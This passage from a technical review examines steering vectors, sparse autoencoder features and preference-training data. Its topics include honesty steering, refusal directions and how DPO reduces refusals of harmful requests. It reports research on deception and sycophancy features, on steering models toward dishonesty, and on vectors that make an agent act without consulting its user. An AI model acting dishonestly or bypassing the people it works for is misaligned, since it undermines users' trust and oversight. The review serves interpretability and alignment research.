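*AntiPaSTO* uses template pairs that contrast prompts such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same text. It reads activations at the last token, before the model has answered. The paper calls the two activations $h_{\text{cho}}$ and $h_{\text{rej}}$, for chosen and rejected, although the pairs require no preference labels and no one chose between responses.

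The difference between these activations defines a reference axis. The method then trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, with a coefficient $\alpha$ that can be set to +1 or -1. The loss is lower when the two settings move activations in opposite directions along the axis, and penalties keep the text coherent. Because the method changes the weights, a researcher would have to measure the resulting shift in activations before comparing it with a chosen-minus-rejected vector.

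The main test used 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. The score rises when answers flip in the intended direction and falls when they flip in the wrong direction or on unrelated questions. In the small Gemma 3 1B model, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2 out of 100, compared with 4.5 for simple prompts, 13.0 for carefully engineered ones and 0 for activation addition. But AntiPaSTO also flipped 47% of answers to control questions, such as which colour the model prefers. Activation addition flipped no answers, so its strength may have been too low for a fair comparison.

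The dilemmas also test whether a model recommends honest actions, which differs from the three meanings of honesty above because a model that sincerely recommends a white lie is being honest. Even by this measure, steering did not always have the intended effect. In one example, a person who is late for work after a party asks whether to tell their boss a white lie. Steering OLMo 3 7B towards honesty raised the log-odds of recommending the lie from 0.625 to 1.125, and steering towards dishonesty raised them to 1.0.

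*AntiPaSTO* leaves a comparison with supervised steering methods to future work, so there is no evidence on whether its learned shift resembles a direction derived from preference labels. Applying DPO-like losses to activations made the model's outputs collapse, but this result is about the loss function, not human preferences.

The paper applies its method to OLMo 3 at successive stages of training. In the standard chat version, the score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO. In the reasoning version, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. Scores typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds, so these changes are too small to show that preference training made honesty harder to steer.

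## Do sparse autoencoder features agree with difference vectors and probes?

SAE features agree only loosely with difference vectors and probes. A difference vector usually spreads over many features, each covering a narrow part of it. The features a researcher finds also depend on the SAE they use and how they pass the difference through it. Researchers have compared the methods for formatting, sentiment and a few other attributes, but apparently not for refusal, harm or honesty in ordinary preference pairs.

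### Two ways to read a difference through an SAE

A researcher can either run each response through the SAE and subtract the feature strengths, or compute the difference vector first and run that through the SAE. The two methods would give the same answer if the encoder were linear and had no bias. But a feature's strength is $\text{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$, leaving out the threshold, and both the ReLU and the bias can make the answers differ.

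Suppose a feature has a bias of 86, and $w_j\cdot x$ is -84 on the chosen response and -87 on the rejected one. The feature strengths are 2 and 0, so encoding each response and then subtracting gives 2. For the difference vector, $w_j\cdot x$ is 3, and adding the bias gives 89. If the responses swapped places, the two methods would give -2 and 83. Encoding the difference makes the feature look strongly preferred whichever response was chosen.

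The bias of 86 comes from a real, public SAE used in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024). They computed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 multiple-choice pairs in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They then passed the steering vector and a vector of zeros through the SAE. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors. The top one, feature 4888, had a strength of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zero vector, so the output mostly reflected the SAE's biases.

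Stretching the steering vector to the length of a normal activation doesn't solve this. Normal activations share a large component that points against feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a large bias to offset it. Subtracting activations to get the steering vector removes the shared component, but the SAE still adds the bias.

The ReLU causes a separate problem. It sets negative values to zero, so encoding the difference vector loses every feature that is more active on the negative side of the pairs. Mayne and colleagues found that these made up 51.2% of the features active on either side. About half would be expected even if the features had nothing to do with corrigibility, so many of the lost features may not matter.

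Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE can also produce false positives. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pointed against its direction. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either the positive or the negative prompts, but its direction has a cosine of -0.82 with that of feature 14004. The SAE therefore gave feature 3517 a positive strength. In preference data, a feature for something annotators disliked could disappear in the same way, and an unrelated feature could appear to represent something they liked.

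### Encoding before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each activation before subtracting, though they left testing this to future work. We can write any activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$:

$$a = b + \sum_j z_j(a)\, f_j + e(a)$$

Averaging over the chosen and rejected responses and subtracting gives

$$\bar d = \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{\,+} - \bar z_j^{\,-}\right) f_j + \left(\bar e^{\,+} - \bar e^{\,-}\right)$$

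The decoder bias $b$ cancels, so the chosen-minus-rejected vector equals the sum of the feature differences, whose coefficients can be negative, plus any difference in the average error. The error difference could be important because SAE errors are often large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that its SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. Chosen and rejected activations differ little on average, so even a slight systematic difference in error could be a large part of the vector.

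Encoding activations before comparing them is now common. Liu and colleagues do it in SparseRM, as does *DSPA*. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a version of it as a baseline, building a steering vector from only the largest positive and negative feature differences.

Another approach skips the encoder and searches for a short list of features, with positive or negative weights, that adds up to the vector. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this for steering vectors that change which object a vision-language model sees in an image. Approximations with as few as 20 features steered about as well as the original vectors. Features with positive weights were active on images of the target class, and those with negative weights were active on images of the opposing class. The list may not be unique, because when two features point in nearly opposite directions,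 as features 14004 and 3517 do, a negative weight on one can replace a positive weight on the other.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a new SAE on steering vectors, with no decoder bias, so that difference vectors are its normal input. The SAE still cannot give a feature a negative weight, so a concept and its opposite would need separate features.

### Feature splitting and cosines with probes

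SAEs often represent one broad concept with several narrow features, such as separate ones for bold text in Markdown and in LaTeX. Researchers call this feature splitting. It lowers the cosine between any one feature and a difference vector, even when the methods agree. Suppose a difference vector is the equal sum of $m$ features of length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of $c$. The cosine between one feature and the whole vector is

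$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)c}{m}}$$

If a vector is the sum of ten perpendicular features of equal length, its cosine with each feature is 0.32. With a hundred such features, the cosine is 0.10. If the ten features have cosines of 0.5 with each other, it rises to 0.74. So a low cosine between a "refusal" feature and a refusal vector could mean that the feature is only one of many that make up the vector.

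Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, measured cosines between SAE features and probe directions trained on the same activations. They ranked features by how much each differed between positive and negative examples, using four scores. For sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, the cosine fell roughly exponentially with rank. The features most similar to the probe ranked near the top under every score, so the two methods overlap. But several low-ranked features were also similar to the probe, which the paper attributes to feature splitting.

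If that is right, a list of the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses will miss parts of some concepts. A steering experiment in the same paper supports this. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets of 100 steered better than the top 100 features.

### Removing one formatting habit during DPO

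The closest comparison of the tools in real preference training is about formatting. DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset, makes Llama 3.1 8B use more bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Bhalla and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning each of these habits in turn, and checked how this affected the other four.

They needed a score $s(x,y)$ for how strongly a response shows the attribute. They took it from SAE features, from a difference of means or from a linear probe, among other tools. In one method, reward shaping, they subtracted the score from the reward:

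$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

In another, token filtering, they removed the tokens that the tool flagged from the training signal. They then counted each attribute by searching the model's answers for the relevant characters, and reported how far its rate had returned to the level before DPO:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate with the intervention}}{\text{rate after DPO} - \text{rate after SFT}}$$

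For example, if DPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 20% to 60%, and the intervention lowered it to 30%, recovery would be 75%.

All the tools strongly affected attributes they were not aimed at. With token filtering, a linear probe for one attribute worked like a general style detector and reduced every attribute. SAE features affected the other attributes less, but they also reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues think feature splitting probably explains both results, because a narrow feature for bold text doesn't affect tables but also misses bold text in other contexts.

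This explanation is plausible but untested. A weaker intervention would change the other attributes less, so the fairest measure is how much they changed relative to the target. Using all the features for bold text together would also help test the explanation. If splitting is the cause, the effect on bold text should grow while the effect on tables stays small.

The probe result is a little surprising, because probes can account for correlations between attributes, though here that would require enough training examples with bold text and no other formatting. Refusal and harmlessness also tend to occur together, so a probe for either could similarly become a general safety detector.

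### Do features steer better than differences?

Liu and colleagues also compared how well the tools steer the model. The table shows success rates, in percent, on three tasks: resolving conflicts between the prompt and what the model has learned, changing sentiment, and making text less toxic. The SAE column uses the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples.

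| Model and task | No steering | Difference of means | Probe | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 |

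SAE features did better than the difference of means in five of the six rows. By the equation above, the difference of means is nearly the sum of all the feature differences, so the SAE method roughly keeps the largest parts and drops the rest. The dropped parts may have been mostly noise or unrelated attributes. The SAE vectors may also have steered more strongly, since they lowered the fluency score for sentiment in Llama from 4.43 to 3.98, while the difference of means lowered it only to 4.37. All six SAE scores rose, some only slightly, when features pointing in similar directions to the selected ones were added to recover concepts split across several features.

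Single features are less reliable. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with one feature at a time. To make the model answer in JSON, a data format, Xie looked for features that were among the strongest only when the prompt asked for JSON. Three had labels about JSON, but steering with them succeeded only 44%, 26% and 0% of the time. The difference of means succeeded 98% of the time, but it made every answer begin with "fastjson", so it may have contained a cue for that word as well as the general idea of JSON.

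For writing in lower case, the same procedure gave two features with labels about topics such as audio and punctuation. Steering with them worked 91% and 92% of the time, close to the 96% for the difference of means. In mathematics, Xie found that steering with a reasoning-related SAE feature, at a strength that decreased over the course of the answer, outperformed the difference of means.

A feature's label is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that affect the output. Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature is active, so they describe its response to the input. Researchers also find the features that differ between chosen and rejected responses by running the model on finished text, so these features could describe the pairs accurately and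 still have little effect on the output when used for steering.

Features related to honesty need to be labelled with particular care. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, and could use them to change the model's behaviour. But they warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent lies without producing any.

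### Five traits, one behaviour

Directions built from SAE features can differ in angle but have similar effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes on SAE feature strengths for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Yap added up the feature directions, weighted by the probe, to get one steering vector per trait, then ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 tasks with each vector.

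At the main strength tested, all five vectors made the model more likely to act without asking the user. No two had a cosine above 0.086. Yap concludes that they all move the model along one axis, from deferring to acting independently. But most of the vectors came from different layers, so the cosines between them mean little. The vectors for tool use and risk-taking are easier to compare because they came from the same SAE, and their cosine was -0.065.

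The single axis is partly a result of the scoring. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, even if it did nothing. With the risk vector, the model called no tools in 70% of runs, compared with 38% without steering. The deference vector should have made the model ask more, but the model asked less. Perhaps any large disturbance has this effect. A random vector would have tested this, but none of the 35 steering conditions used one.

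The tool-use and risk vectors came from the same SAE, and their probes each explained about 79% of the variation in the trait they predicted. But the tool-use vector made the model search the web far more often, while the risk vector mainly suppressed its tool calls. So a probe on SAE features, like one on ordinary activations, can predict a trait without yielding a vector that controls it.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

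In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same Llama 3 8B activations, changing only the random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs.

Such studies pair features by cosine similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict test for a shared feature. The encoder directions $w_j$ and the dictionary directions $f_j$ must give the same pairing, and both cosines must exceed 0.7.

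*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used this test to see how much training data SAEs need. It compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 500 million tokens with ones trained on less data.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same pairing | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same pairing | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
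| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference SAE, even when few features matched. Agreement on the pairing alone was weak evidence that two features represented the same concept. For example, one pair had cosines of about 0.5, but the label in one SAE was about medical topics and the label in the other was about mathematical expressions and code.

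An SAE can lack a feature that another SAE finds and still capture the same information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that when a feature does not reappear in another SAE, that SAE often still recovers the subspace the feature lies in, but divides it into different features. This fits the equation for $\bar d$, because two SAEs with small errors must give nearly the same sum of feature differences but can split that sum among different features.

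For preference data, whether a refusal feature appears among the top ten could therefore depend on the SAE's random seed. Comparing groups of features, for example with the overlap measure for subspaces, would be more reliable. A convincing label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible, since automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random features.

### Scoring responses with SAE features

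Some researchers build preference learning directly on SAE features, which makes it possible to see what gets rewarded. In SARM, a reward model from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the score of a response is a weighted sum of feature strengths at its last token. If $u_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, the gap between two responses is

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \sum_j u_j\left[z_j(x,y^+) - z_j(x,y^-)\right]$$

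The weights are therefore a linear probe on chosen-minus-rejected differences in feature strength. They can diverge from the average of those differences for the same reason that a probe can diverge from a difference of means.

Zhang and colleagues trained SARM on the Skywork preference dataset and had GPT-4o label the features. They give two examples of features with positive weights, one labelled as calculations and programming and the other as ethical considerations. Two examples with negative weights have labels about offensive content and harmful advice. This suggests that preference training can reward and penalise features related to harm. But these examples were selected from tens of thousands of features, and some labels are doubtful. For example, the texts for "ethical considerations" include an invitation to ask further questions and a suggestion to discuss equality instead, which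 sounds like the end of a refusal.

A further test identified the feature that best separated chosen from rejected responses in safety-related pairs. Changing its weight raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and barely affected the other responses. So safety-related pairs can identify a feature that is active on safe responses, though it might represent refusal rather than harmlessness. The test grouped bad responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, which could hide a change in the bad ones.

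SARM's performance does not depend entirely on meaningful features. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the SAE encoder. Training also changed the layers below the SAE, so the labelled features are those of the finished reward model and may not match the original Llama model's.

### Preference training through SAE features

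Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small adapter that gets a frozen model to write preferred responses by changing only its SAE features. The adapter strengthens or weakens features at each token. They trained it on UltraFeedback pairs with the SimPO loss, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A fixed steering vector lowered this loss much less effectively, which fits the earlier evidence that the best direction depends on the prompt.

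A language model sorted the features by their labels. "Style" covered formatting and punctuation, and "alignment" covered ethics, safety and honesty. Style features made up 12% of active features in the unmodified 9B model and about 42% in the adapter's changes, while the share of alignment features fell from 19% to about 9%. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss.

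| Condition | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| No changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| No changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| No changes to either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Without the style changes, the 2B model lost more than half of its improvement and the 9B model lost about a fifth. Without the alignment changes, they lost about 1% and 6%, respectively. This agrees with the evidence that length and formatting are large parts of the chosen-minus-rejected difference in many datasets.

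However, style features were not essential in the larger model. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that could not use them, the 9B model still reached a loss of 2.62, while the 2B model's loss was much higher, at 3.90.

The adapter also badly damaged the models' writing. On AlpacaEval, the 9B model's win rate fell from 35% to 0.2%, and it no longer solved any GSM8K problems. Avoiding style features raised the win rate only to 6%. The results therefore show which features an adapter can use to lower the loss. Ordinary preference training usually leaves a model able to write coherently, so it may rely on different features. Because the alignment group combines ethics, safety and honesty, the results also can't show whether training rewarded one of these and penalised another.

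## Do the differences in the data predict what preference training changes?

Chosen-minus-rejected differences predict many of the changes DPO makes to a model's answers, including one that developers probably didn't want, a loss of refusals. The predictions are better for broad habits than for behaviour on particular kinds of prompt. But they concern the text a model writes, and it is still unclear whether training moves the model's activations along the chosen-minus-rejected vector.

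### Auditing Dolci before training

Bhalla and colleagues ran the most thorough test, using Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, as in their formatting experiment. Dolci contains about 260,000 preference pairs. Ai2, the institute behind Dolci and the Olmo models, publishes both the pairs and the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can check such predictions. The main version of the audit has six steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama on Dolci's SFT examples, then train an SAE with about 65,000 features on the activations of the resulting model.
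2. Group the features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 groups.
3. For each pair, add up how often each group is active on the two responses together, then sort pairs with similar totals into 512 data clusters.
4. Score how much more each feature group appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one.
5. Compare the average score inside each data cluster with the average outside it.
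6. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep only results with the same sign in both.

Step 4 uses the earlier score, in which each feature counts +1 if it is active only on the chosen response and -1 if it is active only on the rejected one. For pair $i$, $u_{i,m}$ is the average over the features in group $m$. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens. Step 5 then computes, for data cluster $k$,

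$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average } u_{i,m} \text{ inside cluster } k \;-\; \text{average } u_{i,m} \text{ outside it}$$

Suppose a group has ten refusal features. If six are active only on the rejected response and one only on the chosen response, the pair scores -0.5. If scores average -0.30 for requests about crime and -0.05 for other requests, $\Delta$ is -0.25, which suggests that the data discourage refusals of requests about crime in particular.

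Step 3 clusters the pairs on the sum of the two responses' activity because clustering on the difference would make the test circular. Each cluster would contain pairs with similar winners, and step 5 would only recover that similarity.

Comparing the inside of a cluster with the outside removes dataset-wide effects, such as longer chosen responses activating more features overall. It also hides any real preference that is equally strong in every cluster. If bold text were 20 points more common in chosen responses on every topic, $\Delta$ would be zero in every cluster. An auditor therefore needs the plain averages as well.

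A second version of the audit starts by grouping features of the prompts. It then finds the prompts that express each group most strongly and compares the chosen and rejected responses to those prompts. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, offers an interactive viewer for both versions. It cautions that the test statistics are suitable for ranking results but should not be treated as literal p-values.

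### How well did the predictions hold up?

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO, and measured how much each feature group changed. The main version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). The prompt-based version's predictions accounted for 58%, probably because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

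The comparison is between two differences in text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z(x,y^+) - z(x,y^-)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[z(x,y_{\text{after}}) - z(x,y_{\text{before}})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the SAE features of a response, and $y_{\text{before}}$ and $y_{\text{after}}$ are the answers from the two models. The second difference compares the two models' answers, whereas a training shift compares two models on the same text. A high $R^2$ therefore means the model's answers changed in the same ways that chosen responses differ from rejected ones. The internal change that caused this could be in a different direction.

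Length could account for part of the match. If chosen responses are longer and DPO makes answers longer, many features will be more common both in the chosen responses and in the trained model's answers. Predicting the changes from length alone would show how much the other features add. The prompts also came from the training dataset, so the figure may be lower for new kinds of prompt.

### The loss of refusals

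The audit found groups of pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. This suggested DPO would weaken refusals, and it did on safety benchmarks. The table shows how often four models gave harmful responses and how often they complied with harmless requests. "Filtered" means the researchers removed the 5% of pairs that seemed to discourage refusal most.

| Model | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, DPO | Harmful, filtered | Harmless, SFT | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, filtered |
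|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 88% | 98% | 94% |

DPO made all four models comply more with both kinds of request, so they became less inclined to refuse in general. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* notes that the same training also improved the models' general performance. The Tulu model was trained on a different preference dataset, so the drop in refusals isn't unique to Dolci.

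The filtering result is also evidence that a refusal direction can identify which response pairs teach a model to comply, even though it is computed at the end of the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues computed a standard refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, then projected the response tokens of each preference pair onto it. They removed the pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one. After training on the remaining data, all four models gave fewer harmful responses than after ordinary DPO, and three gave far fewer than before DPO. The refusal direction need not closely match the chosen-minus-rejected difference for this to work, because ranking pairs is easier than recovering a direction.

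Reward shaping, which here used the same refusal scores to change the DPO loss, increased refusals further. Harmful responses fell to between 0.3% and 4.0%, but three of the models then complied with fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO.

### Did DPO damage the refusal direction?

A model that refuses less may have lost its refusal direction, or it may still have the direction but use it less. To find out which, Bhalla and colleagues added the SFT model's refusal vector to each trained model at various positive and negative strengths and counted refusals on 200 new prompts. Plotting refusals against strength gives a dose-response curve. They then repeated the test with a vector recomputed from each trained model. The new vector should work better than the old one if DPO had rotated the direction, and neither should work well if DPO had disabled it.

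After ordinary DPO, the old and new vectors both controlled refusals, and their curves were mostly similar. DPO seems to have made the model less likely to refuse without breaking the mechanism that the vectors act on. The two vectors may still have a low cosine similarity, since quite different vectors can have similar effects on refusals.

The exception was a group of models that the researchers steered on chosen responses during DPO to try to strengthen refusals. Both vectors then became less effective at making these models comply. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for working around the steering when the data reinforce the opposite behaviour. A training method can therefore change how well a concept vector works, even though ordinary DPO did not.

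*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for character traits. Trait vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, and the traits were suppressed mainly during DPO. This also suggests that DPO changes how strongly a model expresses traits it already represents.

### A correct prediction may not identify the cause

The prompt-based audit predicted four odd behaviours, and all four became more common after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent three of them by removing the relevant preference pairs before training. For fan fiction, they scored how closely stories followed an inappropriate genre, and for physics, they scored how much the model praised nonsensical questions.

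| Behaviour, measured on 100 prompts | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Invented web links | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Physics praise score | 1.32 | 2.18 | not tested |

Removing the pairs hardly helped. For the web links, the researchers removed 3.75% of the dataset, and the model still produced nearly ten times as many invented links as before DPO. Other pairs may teach related habits, such as adding more references of every kind. The SFT data also contained many more examples of the fan fiction than the preference data, so DPO may have amplified something the model had already learned.

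General sycophancy shows another limit of predicting training effects from the data. The model was already highly sycophantic after SFT, and DPO changed its scores only slightly. When a behaviour is already near its maximum, even a large difference in the data can't increase it much. A small difference may still matter if it reinforces an existing tendency.

### Projecting the data onto concept vectors

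The audit lets an SAE suggest the concepts. An auditor who already has a concept in mind can instead project the training data onto its vector. Chen and colleagues introduced a version of this for fine-tuning in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a concept vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. SFT data have no rejected responses, so the method compares each training response $y$ with the response $y_0$ that the model would naturally have given:

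$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(x,y) - h(x,y_0)\right)\cdot v\right]$$

Chen and colleagues found that this projection predicted how much a trait would change after fine-tuning. If a dataset consists of flattering replies and the model usually answers plainly, the projection onto a sycophancy vector should be positive. The natural extension to DPO replaces $y$ with the chosen response and $y_0$ with the rejected one.

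Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, did this for the values that Olmo 3 7B expresses. For each value, they took the dot product of a value vector with the activation difference on each preference pair. The average of these dot products is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i,y_i^+) - h(x_i,y_i^-)\right]\cdot v_k = \bar d\cdot v_k$$

The prediction for each concept equals the dot product of the chosen-minus-rejected vector with that concept's vector. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes after DPO. This study comes closest to directly testing whether the chosen-minus-rejected vector contains named concepts that affect training.

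*Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, describes a test of 43,960 questions, each of which set two of 265 values, such as intellectual property rights and creative freedom, against each other. A language model judged how strongly each answer favoured the two values, and the researchers ranked the values from these judgements. They computed the value vectors from example answers. A random 1% of the preference data gave nearly the same predictions as the full dataset, which suggests that the signal was spread across many pairs.

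However, the 265 values are far from independent. In the original test, answers that strongly favoured some values were usually refusals, and the value vectors shared a large component. If all the values lay on one line from safe to unsafe, someone who guessed only that DPO would make Olmo less safe could predict the whole ranking. The correlation of 0.741 might therefore reflect one correct prediction about refusals, repeated across many values.

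To test this, the researchers wrote new questions that models were unlikely to refuse. The predictions were still somewhat informative, but the changes followed a pattern related to safety. The activation method sometimes predicted the changes better than each value's refusal rate did, so in those cases it captured more than refusal. It performed poorly for a model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen response may itself be harmful. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

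The method also predicts only which values will rise relative to others. A positive dot product for honesty, for example, doesn't mean that the model will become more honest, because all the value vectors may share a general component with the dataset.

Bhalla and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they planted the traits themselves. They rewrote about 5% of Dolci's SFT responses and replaced about 5% of its preference pairs so that the favoured answers were, for example, overconfident or full of references to goblins. Vectors computed from separate examples distinguished answers with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Using the vectors for reward shaping during DPO greatly reduced the planted traits. The conditions were favourable, though, because the same language model wrote both the examples and the planted responses, and ordinary preference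 data don't contain such clear contrasts.

### Finding the pairs behind a behaviour

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a change in behaviour back to the preference pairs that caused it. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B often complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a request to write a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The SFT model had usually refused these requests.

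They collected 150 such requests and computed a behaviour vector, using the SFT model's activations for both answers:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[h_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_{\text{DPO}}) - h_{\text{SFT}}(x,y_{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

Since the DPO model complied and the SFT model refused, $b$ is close to a reversed refusal vector computed from response tokens. Across the 378,000 preference pairs, the cosine between $b$ and the chosen-minus-rejected difference ranged from -0.63 to about 0.59. In the pairs with the highest cosines, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The pair with the lowest cosine had the opposite pattern.

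These cosines are higher than the 0.1 to 0.5 that seemed plausible for the standard refusal direction, so reading both vectors from response tokens may improve the match considerably. But they are the most extreme of hundreds of thousands of pairs. In the average, pairs that reward refusals partly cancel pairs that penalize them, as the earlier derivation for mixed data predicts.

Xiao and Aranguri also tested whether the highest-ranked pairs had caused the behaviour. Harmful responses fell by 63% when they removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO, and by 78% when they swapped those pairs' labels instead. Removing all the data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written responses reduced harmful responses by 84%. Ranking by activations worked better than a language model judge or a gradient-based method when they removed the largest numbers of pairs, but worse than both when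 they removed the fewest.

Such success may depend on the behaviour and the data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar test on 25,000 SFT examples. The test used probes, language-model judges and activation differences to choose which examples to remove before retraining, and compared these methods with random removal. The main result was that filtering worked much worse than expected. Together with the fan fiction and web links in Dolci, this suggests that finding examples of a behaviour is much easier than preventing a model from learning it.

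### Does DPO add a single vector?

Raina and colleagues claim that DPO comes close to just adding one vector to a model's activations, which would make its effects much easier to predict. They start from the earlier identity for two candidate next tokens, with $v = e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$. The gradient of the gap between the tokens' log-probabilities is $v$ whatever the activation, so moving along $v$ is the fastest way to favour the preferred token.

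As Jafari and colleagues point out, the identity doesn't extend to whole responses. Once two responses differ, the model predicts their next tokens from different activations. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{h_t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = e_{y_t} - \sum_w \pi(w\mid x,y_{<t})\,e_w$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the output embeddings of all possible next tokens $w$. It no longer cancels between the responses, and the gradient changes at every token.

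The direction $v$ also changes from one preference pair to another. If 10,000 pairs had unrelated vectors of equal length, the length of their average would be about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 1%, of the length of each vector. A common direction could still emerge if the same tokens kept recurring, for example if many rejected responses began with "I" and many chosen ones with "Sure". The derivation doesn't guarantee this, so it would have to be measured.

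In one test, Raina and colleagues computed the gradient at many points around an activation and found that the gradients all pointed the same way. This test could not have failed, because the formula makes every gradient parallel to $v$ for a fixed pair of tokens. The result therefore does not show whether different pairs share a direction.

Their main experiment compares Llama 2 7B before and after DPO on two preference datasets. They computed the training shift $v^\star$ from final-layer activations on new prompts. The shifts on most individual prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$. In a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the shifts they account for, the second singular value was less than a tenth of the first.

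This is good evidence for a common shift in the final layer, but it doesn't identify what the shift represents. Suppose DPO moves every activation by 10 units in a direction related to the general style of a chat assistant, and by another 3 units in a perpendicular direction that depends on the prompt. Each shift would have a cosine of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+3^2}} \approx 0.96$$

with the common direction. Changes in refusal or honesty could all be in the smaller part. Repeating DPO with shuffled labels would show how much of the common shift depends on people's preferences.

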